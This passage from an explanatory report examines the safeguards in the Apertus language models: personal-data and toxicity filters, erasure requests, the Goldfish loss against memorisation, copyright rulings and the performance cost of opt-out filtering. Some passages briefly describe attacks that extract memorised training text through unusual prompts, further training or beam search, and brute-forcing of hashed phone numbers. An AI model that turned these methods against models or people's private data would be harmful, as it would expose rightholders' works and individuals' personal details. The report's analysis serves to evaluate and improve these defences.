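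The filter removes details a fraudster might use but leaves the one the GDPR protects most strictly. It also removes less than the project's legal advisers had in mind, since Rosenthal and Veraldi's examples of automatic redaction include phone numbers, social security numbers, addresses and names. The project reused the filter for Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, according to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

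Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not apply the patterns to code and mathematics, where false alarms are common. A software version such as 10.4.0.2 has the same form as an IP address. If a collection of code contained a million such numbers, and 50,000 were the addresses of real people's devices, the pattern would replace all million, and 95% of the replacements would damage harmless code. But the exemption can leave personal data in place, because programmers often put their names and email addresses at the top of a file. The StarCoderData collection also includes GitHub issues, in which people discuss software problems in ordinary prose. Any redaction there was done by the dataset's compilers.

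### Error rates and the cost of a better detector

Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the filter as "best-effort" and report no error rate for it. A useful report would include the filter's *recall*, the share of personal details it finds, and its *precision*, the share of its replacements that were personal details. Because the pipeline code is public, an outside group could measure both by having people mark every personal detail in a few thousand documents per language and then running the filter on the same documents. The results would depend heavily on what counts as a personal detail. In the forum post, the patterns find every standard email address and bank account number, but only two of the eight or so details that point to the family.

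A better detector would use a neural network that reads each sentence and labels the names, places and phone numbers in it. Even a very good one would make many mistakes on a web corpus. If the corpus contains 10 billion personal details and the detector has 95% recall and precision, it misses 500 million of them and wrongly replaces another 500 million pieces of text.

The computation needed to check the training data depends on the detector's speed. If one chip can check 10,000 tokens per second, checking 15 trillion tokens takes 1.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 417,000 chip-hours. Training on 4,096 chips for three months takes about 8.8 million chip-hours, so the detector would add about 5%. A detector ten times slower would add nearly 50%. A team can reduce this by running its faster filters first, so that the detector reads only the text they keep.

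Rosenthal and Veraldi argue that only highly automated methods with modest computing needs are feasible at this scale, and that anything more would prevent training. An extra 5% would not prevent it. The Apertus team also ran a neural network over its web text in nine languages to find toxic documents, so it could evidently run that kind of filter. But finding every name in a document is harder than scoring the document, and a detector would need labelled examples in each language.

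The team also has to decide which of the detected names to delete. Deleting every name would remove Marie Curie along with private people such as Marlies Tobler, and the model would learn much less history. The team would need a rule for who counts as a public figure, and could use an encyclopedia's list of biographies as a rough one. Even with the names gone, neighbours could easily recognise a nine-year-old in Thun who has epilepsy and whose mother runs a parents' group.

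### The toxicity filter

The filter for harmful text judges a document's content rather than its form. The Apertus team built it for English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese:

1. They took texts that the company PleIAs had scored for bias about race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion and ability, and for violence and abuse. Any score above zero counted as toxic. For Chinese they added a set of labelled comments.
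2. For each language they assembled equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples.
3. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, converted each example into a list of numbers representing its content, and a small network for each language learned to tell the two groups apart.
4. The trained classifiers scored the web documents, and the team dropped the 5% with the highest scores in each language.

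The fixed 5% does not depend on how much of a language's text is toxic. If 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, the filter removes at least four harmless documents for every toxic one. If 8% are toxic, about 3% of the remaining documents will be toxic even with a perfect classifier. A cut-off based on the score would adapt to each language, but the team would have to establish what a given score means in each one. With either cut-off, a survivor's account of abuse may score high because of its subject.

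The team exempted code, mathematics and the two English datasets selected for educational content, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, because it considered them already filtered. FineWeb-Edu supplied the general English web text for the first 5 trillion tokens of the 70B model's training, so the classifier removed no English documents from that stage. Selecting for educational content probably excludes most abusive comments, but it could let through a well-written pamphlet on racial theory.

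About 1,800 of the 1,811 languages have no toxicity classifier, including Russian, Arabic and Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. The team lacked labelled examples for most of them. In these languages, the model therefore learned from web text that had not been filtered for toxicity.

### Toxic text and illegal text

The EU's template for the public summary asks how the provider removed illegal content. The Swiss National AI Institute answers for Apertus 1.5 by describing the toxicity classifier and some quality filters, although many texts are illegal or toxic but not both.

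| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| **Illegal** | A call to attack a minority | A leaked patient file; a pirated novel |
| **Legal** | Insults in a football forum | A recipe |

A toxicity classifier will find some of the illegal texts in the left-hand column but is not designed to detect those on the right. Legality also varies by country. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany and Switzerland but not in the United States. A more direct answer to the template would list the sources the team excluded as unlawful, such as pirate libraries and sites that publish stolen data.

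Apertus 1.5 was also trained on images. The summary mentions removing duplicate images and converting their formats and dimensions, but neither step detects illegal images. Companies that host pictures commonly compare them with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material, and a training team could do the same.

### Erasure requests after training

Suppose Marlies Tobler learns that the forum post was in the training data and asks the Apertus team to erase it. The team can search its corpus for her name, but it will also find other people called Marlies Tobler. Her email address would be a better search term, but the filter has replaced it, so the team has to search the original datasets. It can then exclude the page from future training, but it cannot delete the post from weights already trained on it.

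Rosenthal and Veraldi propose filtering the model's output instead. They compare this to search engines, which may have to suppress a result for certain queries even when the page is lawful and stays online. Apertus's developers promised such a filter in their usage policy, as a regularly updated file of hash values that reflects the erasure requests they have received.

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, and nobody can directly calculate the original text from that string. A chatbot's software could hash each name that the model produces, compare the result with the file, and suppress any match. Using hashes avoids publishing a readable list of the people who asked for erasure. However, hashing protects short, predictable data poorly. There are at most a billion Swiss phone numbers, and a computer can hash all of them within minutes and check which are on the list.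 The filter can also miss variants of a name, because "M. Tobler" and "Marlies Tobler" have completely different hashes. If it hashes only names, it will also suppress the name of every other Marlies Tobler.

Such a file would help most with a hosted chatbot whose operator applies it, since users would no longer see the suppressed details and the model would not need retraining. The usage policy makes people who run the weights themselves independent controllers of personal data, but someone who receives a redistributed copy under the model's Apache 2.0 licence may never have accepted the policy. The file also could not make the model anonymous in the EDPB's sense, because anyone with the weights could leave it out and try to extract the data.

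In July 2026, ten months after the release, the page for the original weights, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, still stated that no output filter was available and that users should check back regularly. The page for the new version, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, no longer includes a promise to provide one. The developers instead intend to update the filters in their data pipeline after erasure requests and release new weights at least twice a year, and they advise users to switch to them every six months.

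New weights would be a better remedy than a filter if the developers trained them from scratch without the erased text. Apertus 1.5 instead continued from the first version's weights, with 2 trillion more training tokens for the 70B model and 4 trillion for the 8B model. If the next release is made the same way, it will still start from weights trained on the forum post, even if the new training text excludes the post. Further training may make the details harder to elicit, which the developers could test by prompting the old and new versions with the start of the post. The old version also remains available, and people downloaded the original 70B weights 528 times in the month before late July 2026.

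## Training the model not to repeat its data

Prompting a model with the start of a text can expose copyrighted works it has memorised, as well as leftover personal data. A model can store only a tiny part of its corpus word for word, but it may memorise a poem or song lyric that hundreds of websites have copied.

### The Munich judgments

GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine songs by well-known German authors. It argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT repeated large parts of them verbatim in answer to simple questions (Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025)). On 11 November 2025 the Munich court upheld most of GEMA's claims.

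The Munich court found that the copies of song lyrics in OpenAI's models and in ChatGPT's answers both infringed copyright. Part of the evidence was that the models gave the tokens of the lyrics very high probabilities, often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception, but the court said that memorisation serves no continuing mining purpose and leaves a reproduction in the trained model.

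According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in both the model and its outputs, or face a fine of up to €250,000 or imprisonment for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose how much it copied and earned, and pay damages. The court dismissed only a claim that attributing altered lyrics to their authors had violated the authors' personality rights. It recognised that a provider can't easily remove data from a trained model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements (Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*).

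OpenAI appealed the judgment in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The regional court chose not to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice and pointed to the pending *Like Company* case.

In July 2026 the same Munich court ordered the American music generator Suno to pay damages in another GEMA case, as Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema*. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026), from a journalists' union, lists the infringements the court found for six compositions. Suno had copied them for training in the United States, its model had memorised them, and it had offered that model and its outputs to the public. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a work in compressed form with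 some loss. This view contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

If the Munich reasoning survives, publishers of open weights face the greatest legal risk from memorisation, because each download would arguably make another copy of whatever the model had memorised. The operator of a hosted chatbot can block a lyric before it reaches the user.

Trying to remove memorized text after training is also unreliable. Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues, who extracted training text from commercial chatbots with unusual prompts, and from GPT-4 and LLaMA2-Chat by training them further on a small dataset. Anyone can train an open model further in this way. Unlearning methods require the developer to know which texts to remove. The Apertus team therefore changed the training objective.

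### The ordinary loss and the Goldfish loss

The ordinary loss measures how badly the model predicts each token from the tokens before it:

L(θ) = −(1/N) · Σ log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1); θ)

Here N is the number of tokens, x_i is the token at position i, and P is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to that token. A correct token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01. If the same passage comes up many times, training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the probability of each token in it towards 1. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* that a model that gives each token a probability of 0.999 will reproduce 256 tokens without an error 77% of the time.

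Their Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the sum:

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) · Σ G_i · log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1); θ)

The mask G_i is 0 for about one token in k and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of tokens included in the loss. Suppose a song has the line "the ferry left at nine and took my winter coat", and the mask falls on "winter". The model still reads "winter" when it learns to predict "coat", but it is never trained to predict "winter" itself. When a user later asks for the song, the model has to guess the word after "took my". If it writes "heart", it has to continue a line it has never seen, and it usually drifts away from the original.

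The mask has to fall on the same word in every copy of the song. If it fell at random, the model would learn "winter" from the second copy. Masking every fiftieth token doesn't work either, because a news agency report may appear on one site under a long headline and on another after an advertisement, which shifts the count. Hans and colleagues therefore let the text itself decide, by computing a hash from the tokens just before each position. Apertus's version, which the data loader applies before training, works as follows:

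1. It takes a window of 50 consecutive tokens.
2. It multiplies their identification numbers together and reduces the product to a position in a fixed table of random numbers between 0 and 1.
3. If the number at that position is below 1/k, it masks the token at the end of the window.

The same 50 tokens always lead to the same table entry, so identical passages have identical gaps. The main text of the Apertus report describes the mask as randomly sampled for each batch, which would defeat the purpose because copies of a passage would have different gaps. However, the algorithm in the report's appendix uses the hash. The training code is public, so an auditor can check which description is right.

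### What one gap in fifty achieves

Apertus uses k = 50, so the loss skips about 2% of tokens, or 0.3 trillion of its 15 trillion. A 200-token passage, about as long as a short song, has four skipped tokens on average. If the model has memorized the rest and predicts each skipped token correctly half the time, its probability of predicting all four correctly is 0.5^4, or about 6%.

The average probability over many such passages is higher because some have fewer than four gaps. Each token has a 2% chance of being a gap, so the model gets it right with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99, and gets 200 in a row right with probability 0.99^200, or 13%. The table shows how this changes with passage length and gap difficulty.

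| Passage | Chance that it has no gap | Exact repetition if the model guesses 50% of gaps | Exact repetition if it guesses 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 36% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 tokens | 1.8% | 13% | 82% |
| 500 tokens | 0.004% | 0.7% | 61% |

The loss therefore does little to stop the model from repeating a chorus or a short poem. It also does little for text so conventional that the model can guess the skipped tokens from its general knowledge of the language. Hans and colleagues assumed in their example that the model guesses 95% of skipped tokens correctly, but with k = 3 the chance of repeating 256 tokens still falls from 77% to 1%.

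Leaving more tokens out of the loss means training on more text. Hans and colleagues found that a model trained with the Goldfish loss matches an ordinary one if both have the same number of scored tokens. With k = 4, they needed 26.7 billion tokens of text to match an ordinary model trained on 20 billion. With k = 50, the extra is only about 2%. The Apertus team chose k = 50 after trials with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Benchmark scores stayed close to those of models trained with the ordinary loss, and the 8-billion Goldfish model did better on most tasks.

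### Evidence from earlier experiments

Hans and colleagues first tried to force memorisation by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. It memorised 84 of the articles verbatim with the ordinary loss and none with the Goldfish loss at k = 4. In a more realistic test, they trained a small model on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With the Goldfish loss at k = 3 or k = 4, it recalled these passages about as poorly as a model that had never seen them.

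*Democratizing AI* (2025) extends the test to models of 70 and 405 billion parameters that other developers had already trained. Further training on repeated text using the Goldfish loss with k = 2 left recall near the level for unseen text. The 405-billion model's recall rose slightly, probably because its original training had included Wikipedia and it had already learned some of the masked tokens. A developer who adds the Goldfish loss late can't protect texts that the model has already memorised.

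### Planting passages in Apertus's training data

To test Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages in the corpus from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books. These long literary texts resemble the books that rightholders are most likely to sue over, but could be used without legal risk. The team sorted the passages into groups and repeated each group 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 128 times. It planted 500 passages per group early in training and 167 new ones per group later. It kept another group out of the corpus as a baseline.

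After training, the team gave the model between 50 and 5,000 tokens from the start of a passage and had it write the next 500. They compared the model's output with the original text using two measures. Rouge-L is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing for other tokens in between, divided by the length of the original. Two unrelated texts score about 0.18, since both contain many words like "the" and "and". The other measure is the length of the longest unbroken run of identical tokens.

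The 8-billion and 70-billion models both stayed at about 0.18 for every number of repetitions and every prompt length. The table gives some results for the larger model with 500-token prompts.

| Times planted | Rouge-L, always choosing the likeliest token | Rouge-L, sampling among likely tokens | Longest identical run when sampling, as a share of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.175 | 1.0% |
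| 1 | 0.184 | 0.178 | 1.0% |
| 32 | 0.185 | 0.180 | 1.0% |
| 128 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 1.2% |

The team generated text both by sampling and by always choosing the most likely token, because the second method tends to make the model loop. Looping text scores low regardless of how much the model remembers. With sampling, the vocabulary was almost as varied as in the original books, and recall was still at the baseline.

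These results are better than the gaps alone can explain. If the model had memorised everything except the masked tokens, it would write an average of about 50 correct tokens before it reached a gap, and the longest run would be around 10% of the text. The longest run was actually about 1%, or six tokens, so the model had not memorised the stretches between the gaps either. The gaps may have disrupted memorisation more widely, or 128 copies may be too few for the model to memorise a text among 15 trillion tokens.

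Settling this would require training a model of Apertus's size on the same data with the ordinary loss, which would cost as much as Apertus did. The nearest comparison is in *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), by members of the Apertus team. After 128 exposures, an 8-billion-parameter model with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most passages, while Goldfish models stayed below 0.4, so such a test can detect memorisation. However, the team's calibration runs used only 83 billion tokens, and planted text made up about 2% of them, compared with less than 0.02% for Apertus.

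A determined attacker could go beyond these two ways of generating text. Hans and colleagues also tried beam search, which follows many candidate continuations and so can try several fillings for each gap. The model with k = 3 still resisted this attack with 30 candidates, but the attack became more effective as k increased. Apertus uses k = 50, which leaves far fewer gaps to fill than k = 3.

### Near-copies

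Of 10,672 probes, 22 had a Rouge-L score of 0.7 or more. All 22 were famous texts, including poems by Keats, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. Copies of these works appear all over the web, and they differ slightly from the planted versions.

Changing a single token changes the hash at every position whose window includes it. Project Gutenberg breaks its lines about every 21.5 tokens, so a 50-token window usually contains two line breaks. A web copy with line breaks in other places has different windows and an unrelated set of gaps. The chance that a given token is a gap in both versions is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500, so the model learns from each version the tokens that are gaps in the other. Differences in spacing can have the same effect by changing how the software divides words into tokens.

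The planted copies of each passage were identical, so the test mainly covered the case in which the hash works best. It revealed the 22 failures because the web happened to contain variants of the same works. Song lyrics, the works at issue in the GEMA case, are among the texts that the loss protects least, because lyric sites break lines differently, add labels such as "Chorus" and make their own typing errors. The loss also protects the opening of any widely quoted passage only weakly, because the hash for its first 50 tokens depends on the text before the passage, which differs from page to page.

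Hans and colleagues recommend normalising the text before hashing, so that invisible differences such as special spaces don't change the hash. Ignoring line breaks as well would deal with the Gutenberg case, but not with changes of wording. Hans and colleagues also used a window of only 13 tokens, which fits more easily between two line breaks. But short windows can match common phrases, so with a window of 7, a model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

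The Apertus team also planted random token sequences with different text in front of them to get around the hash. The planted data and the weights are public, so outside researchers can measure this weakness.

### TildeOpen's limit on repetition

Tilde kept the ordinary loss for TildeOpen and capped the repetition of text in small languages at 2.5 presentations per document. Bergmanis and colleagues cite a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that the risk of memorisation rises at three to four repetitions, and they present the cap as a way to meet the Code of Practice, which asks for technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully copy training content.

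The cap applies only to repetitions that Tilde adds itself. If ten websites carry the same Latvian song and Tilde uses each page 2.35 times, the model trains on the song more than 23 times. The cap therefore depends on deduplication. Tilde removed paragraphs in which a large share of the five-word sequences had already appeared elsewhere. It did this across all the data for most languages, but only within each source for French and German. The English data was too large for this, so Tilde relied on the compilers' deduplication.

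To test recall, Tilde took 965 documents from the last part of the training data, gave the model the first half of each, and compared its continuation with the second half. The main measure, ChrF++, counts short sequences of characters and words that the two texts share. On average the continuations clearly differed from the originals, but 51 documents scored above 45, the level Tilde chose for closer inspection. Of these, 23 were parallel translations, 13 were code and 6 were mathematics, all of which are predictable even without memorisation.

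The remaining nine were mostly short texts on similar topics, but in a few cases the cap had failed. One was a long set of medical instructions in Estonian. The corpus contained it three times in Estonian, twice more in the translation data, and also in other languages. In an English and a French document, the model repeated standard page headers word for word, because Tilde had not deduplicated that dataset as a whole.

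Tilde's test covers every language and type of text in its corpus, while the Apertus test uses only books. But Tilde's test has no group of unseen documents for comparison and did not control how often each document appeared, so it can't show whether 2.5 is a safe limit. A team could easily combine deduplication and a cap with the Goldfish loss. Deduplication and the cap reduce the number of near-copies, which are the loss's main weakness, and the loss offers some protection against exact copies that deduplication misses.

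### Paraphrase, personal facts and the act of training

The Goldfish loss is meant to let a model learn what a text says. In experiments by Hans and colleagues, training on Wikipedia improved Goldfish models' scores on a question-answering test as much as it improved those of ordinary models. A model trained this way can therefore summarise a novel chapter by chapter or translate a song. A translation normally needs the rightholder's permission, but its Rouge-L score against the original would be near zero. The Apertus team planted documents about 100 fictional events, some repeated up to 1,000 times, so that researchers can measure how much a model retains beyond exact wording.

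The loss offers even less protection for facts about people. If the phone number in Marlies Tobler's forum post takes ten tokens, there is an 82% chance (0.98^10) that none of them falls in a gap. The model could also learn that her son has epilepsy from any one of several sentences, each with different gaps. Removing personal data before training is a better safeguard, despite the limits of the filters.

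The Goldfish loss also does not hide which texts a developer used. Hans and colleagues tested whether an attacker who already has a document can tell whether it was in the training data. Their more effective method identified over 60% of training documents even when the model was trained with the Goldfish loss, while wrongly flagging one unseen document in a thousand. This makes little difference for Apertus, whose corpus anyone can rebuild. For models with a secret corpus, rightholders could use the same method to find out whether a developer trained on their work.

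Preventing memorisation does not make the training itself lawful, because the developer has already copied the text into a corpus before the loss applies. In the Suno case the court treated the training copies as a separate infringement, partly because the company had got around YouTube's download restrictions and so had no lawful access to the songs. Suno would have faced that finding even if its model had memorised nothing. Copying web text for training would also infringe, whether or not the model memorised it, if the Court of Justice decided that Article 4 does not cover training. If it decides that Article 4 does cover training, memorisation will become one of the main remaining copyright risks for a developer who respects opt-outs and uses lawful sources.

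## Measuring what the filters cost in performance

The Apertus team found in trials that the Goldfish loss barely changes benchmark scores. The opt-out filter needed a separate test because it removes whole websites, many of them news, health and science sites that developers tend to regard as some of the web's best training material. If a model is clearly worse without these sites, a developer that respects opt-outs is at a disadvantage to competitors that ignore them.

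Fan and colleagues call this cost the data compliance gap. It is the difference in performance between a model trained on unfiltered data and the same model trained on data filtered for opt-outs:

gap = score of the unfiltered model − score of the filtered model

A positive gap between the two models means that the filter hurt performance, provided the models differ only in their training text. The gap varies with the test, the size of the model and the amount of training text. All seven researchers also worked on Apertus, so they had an interest in finding a small gap, but others could repeat most of their experiments on public data.

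### Two ways to measure the gap

The exact way to measure how much filtering lowers performance is to train the model twice from scratch, once on the filtered corpus and once on the unfiltered one. That doubles the cost of pretraining, which few teams can afford for a large model. A cheaper way is to train one model on filtered text only, copy it, and briefly continue training both copies, one on more filtered text and the other on a mixture that includes the removed text. The result is approximate because the model sees the removed text only at the end of training, but the team runs the expensive part of training only once.

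Fan and colleagues did both with models of 1.5 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of the size of the larger Apertus. Their filter removed 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu. In the test from scratch, each model trained on 100 billion tokens. The filtered corpus still holds 4.5 trillion, so the filter changed which text the models trained on but not how much. A project that needs every page it can find, such as one for a small language, would also have less text to train on, and this experiment does not measure that effect.

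### Training from scratch

The researchers also trained a third model to simulate the whole press opting out. They removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers from the filtered corpus, which cut another 4% of the tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ten standard tests of general knowledge and everyday reasoning, along with the score expected from guessing.

| Test | Guessing | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered, no news |
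|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| MMLU | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| PIQA | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| Social IQA | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| LAMBADA | near 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
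| Average | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Average without Winogrande | | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

The average scores show no loss from filtering. Fan and colleagues give an average of 42.6 for the model without news, but its ten scores average 42.75, the same as the filtered model's. The filtered model's lead over the unfiltered one comes entirely from Winogrande, a test in which the model picks one of two words to complete a sentence. All three models did only slightly better than chance on it. Without that test, the unfiltered model leads by 0.3 points.

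CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA have the same weakness. The models scored close to chance on both, so a loss could hardly have shown up. The clearest evidence comes from the four tests where the models did far better than chance: ARC-Easy, PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. On these, the gap ranges from 0.9 points in favour of the unfiltered model to 0.7 in favour of the filtered one. With only one model trained per corpus, differences of that size may be luck. The experiment suggests that filtering lowers a small model's scores by about a point at most on the general skills it has learned.

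On Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions by type, the filtered model did perform worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on claims altered to deceive language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that the structured facts came largely from science and medical sites, and that newspaper articles help a model to resist false claims. A figure that Lawenda cites gives some support to the second explanation. Of the reputable news sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A filter that obeys these files therefore removes more reliable than unreliable reporting, even though it doesn't measure quality.

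Removing all the news publishers did not lower the model's scores on questions about current politics or about facts that change over time. The researchers attribute this to republished articles and other sources of the same facts. Another possible explanation is that a model this small, trained on only 100 billion tokens, retains few news events whichever sources are included.

### Putting the removed text back late

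For the test that used less compute, Fan and colleagues picked three groups from the 50 sites that lost the most text: ten news sites, nine medical sites, and six mathematics and science sites. They restored one group at a time during the last stretch of training. In the longer version of the test, they started with a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained each copy on another 100 billion.

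Only restoring the medical text made a consistent difference. It raised the score on PubMedQA, a set of questions based on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on Pinocchio's questions about health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. Restoring the news sites slightly lowered the score on questions about Reuters articles, from 65.1 to 64.6. Restoring the mathematics and science sites did not change the score on school science questions.

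The medical result could be due to chance, because scores also rose when the restored text had little to do with the questions. Restoring mathematics text raised the health and science score by 1.1 points, and in a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, medical text raised the score on facts that change over time by 1.3. The gain of 2.4 points is about twice as large as these movements, and the gain of 1.6 is only slightly larger. In the shorter run, medical text lowered PubMedQA from 57.4 to 57.0, so the medical result could also be a real effect that emerges only with longer training. Repeating the test with several random starting points would show which explanation is right.

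Filtering had removed about 10 billion tokens from the medical sites, 1.4 billion from the mathematics and science sites, and 1 billion from the news sites. Fan and colleagues mixed each group back in at its natural share, so medical text made up roughly 0.2% of the training data in the last stretch, and news about 0.02%. The news result is weak evidence that news text has little value, because the model was trained on so little of it.

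If the medical gain is real, a short final stage of training was enough to produce it, so a compliant developer building a clinical model could license medical text and add it at the end instead of retraining. The developer may not need to pay for all of the text. One of the nine sites belongs to BioMed Central, which publishes its research articles under open licences, so the developer could get those from a public archive without crawling a site that refuses AI crawlers.

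### What the models knew from the New York Times

The newspaper's articles were among the removed text, so Fan and colleagues also tested how much of them the models had memorized. They prompted each model with the openings of 12,800 articles and compared its continuations with the originals. The longest passage shared by a continuation and its original was on average 8% shorter for the filtered model. Rightholders would want this reduction, although neither of the small models reproduced much of the articles.

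Filtering plausibly reduced knowledge of the articles' content too, but the scores are too close to establish this. On 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions about the events the articles reported, the unfiltered model got 28.9% right and the filtered one 27.5%, a difference of 14 questions. Guessing would give 25%. A model that switched to unfiltered text for its last 10 billion tokens scored 26.9%, lower than the model trained only on filtered text.

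DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that had also written the questions, answered 91.7% of them without seeing the articles. A large model can evidently learn most of these facts, either from the newspaper or from the many sites that repeat its reporting. Testing a large model trained on filtered text would show which source the facts come from.

### What the experiments leave out

Common Crawl already obeys a site's robots.txt when it visits, so the gap measures only the performance lost by applying later opt-outs to pages it had already collected. The comparison excludes text that Common Crawl never had, such as paid archives and pirated books, so it can't measure any advantage a company may gain by licensing the archives or copying the books.

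Filtering could hurt a large model either more or less than a small one. Fan and colleagues point out that larger models memorise more readily, so a large model might benefit more from the removed text. It might equally learn the same facts from copies on other sites, which a small model lacks the capacity to retain.

The experiments cover only English, although the Apertus team filtered its data in other languages too. If a small language's only good newspaper opts out, few other sites may repeat its reporting. Nobody has published a comparable test of the personal data filter, the toxicity filter, or all the safeguards together.

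The share of images a filter removes depends mostly on how it treats sites that nobody has checked for an opt-out. The technical report *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with pictures. Removing only the sites known to have opted out lost about 2% of the images. Keeping only the sites whose robots.txt the team had on file would have lost roughly 96%. The developers chose the first rule, so images from unchecked sites stay in.

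### Training only on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues followed a much stricter policy when they trained the two Comma models on the Common Pile. Each model has 7 billion parameters, and they trained one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on similar amounts of text without restricting itself to open licences.

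Comma's match with Llama 1 and 2 shows that openly licensed text can produce a competent model, which sceptics had doubted. But the Llama models date from 2023 and Comma from 2025, and developers learned a lot about cleaning data in between. Those better methods may have offset a performance penalty from using only openly licensed text. To measure that penalty, someone would have to train a second model on ordinary web text with Comma's recipe.

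The other limit is the supply of text. The Common Pile is less than a seventh the size of the Apertus corpus, so training a Comma model as much as Apertus would mean repeating the same text many times. GPT-NL, the stricter Dutch model, also lacks a matching model trained without its licensing restrictions, so its weak benchmark results do not show how much its licensing policy reduced performance.

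### Apertus against its peers

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the first Apertus with both fully open and open-weight models. Before post-training, the 70-billion-parameter model did about as well as Llama 3.1 70B on general language understanding, averaging 67.5% on six tests against Llama's 67.3%. It had the best score of any model in the comparison on XCOPA, a test of everyday cause and effect in several languages. It was far behind on factual knowledge, scoring 65.2% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, against 75.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 83.3% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

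The table shows some results for the post-trained versions that users talk to. The first column of scores is the average of six tests that the team did not use for any decision during development.

| Model | Released openly | Held-out tests | Mathematics (MATH) | Coding (HumanEval) | Cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Data, code and weights | 51.4 | 30.8 | 73.0 | 61.5 |
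| OLMo 2 32B | Data, code and weights | 58.3 | 44.3 | 69.0 | 58.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Data, code and weights | 49.2 | 51.8 | 89.7 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Weights | 65.8 | 60.3 | 95.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Weights | 64.9 | 67.8 | 95.4 | 66.8 |

Apertus does best in languages and regional knowledge, where its developers invested most. It beat Llama 3.3 70B at translating between German and all six written varieties of Romansh. But it lost in mathematics and coding to SmolLM3, a fully open model from Hugging Face with 3 billion parameters. Publishing the training data therefore doesn't prevent a model from doing well in mathematics and coding.

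Apertus 1.5 improved on almost every test. According to Xu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version leads the fully open models of its class in knowledge, instruction following and cultural tests. It also follows instructions better than the open-weight models they compared it with. The download page for the weights claims "performance comparable to other models of similar size" (Swiss AI), which is too generous as a general statement because the technical report acknowledges that fully open models still trail their open-weight peers.

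### A year of use

Some early users criticised the model harshly, and a few called it "unusable", according to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* In *Apertus tested*, Winkler tried the 70-billion-parameter version. The model explained a search algorithm in excellent French and translated well into Romansh, but it miscounted the letters in "strawberry", got a publisher's founding date wrong and fell into long repetitions in Ladin.

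Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, replied that critics had mistaken Apertus for a Swiss ChatGPT, when it is a base for other people's products (Swissinfo's *Apertus critics “misunderstand” Swiss AI model*). This is a fair answer to people who judged the project by a chatbot that someone else had built on it. It explains less about the benchmark results, because Llama and Qwen are also bases for other products, and the Apertus team released its own chat version.

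People had downloaded Apertus from Hugging Face more than four million times by its first anniversary. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one automated system can download the same files repeatedly. Swissinfo has firmer evidence from Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community. He knows of at least 70 deployments and more than a hundred derived models. Singapore's SEA-LION project adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, partly because researchers can find out exactly what it was trained on. The canton of Ticino decided to use it to translate administrative documents, and its migration office, which handles personal files in many languages, benefits most.

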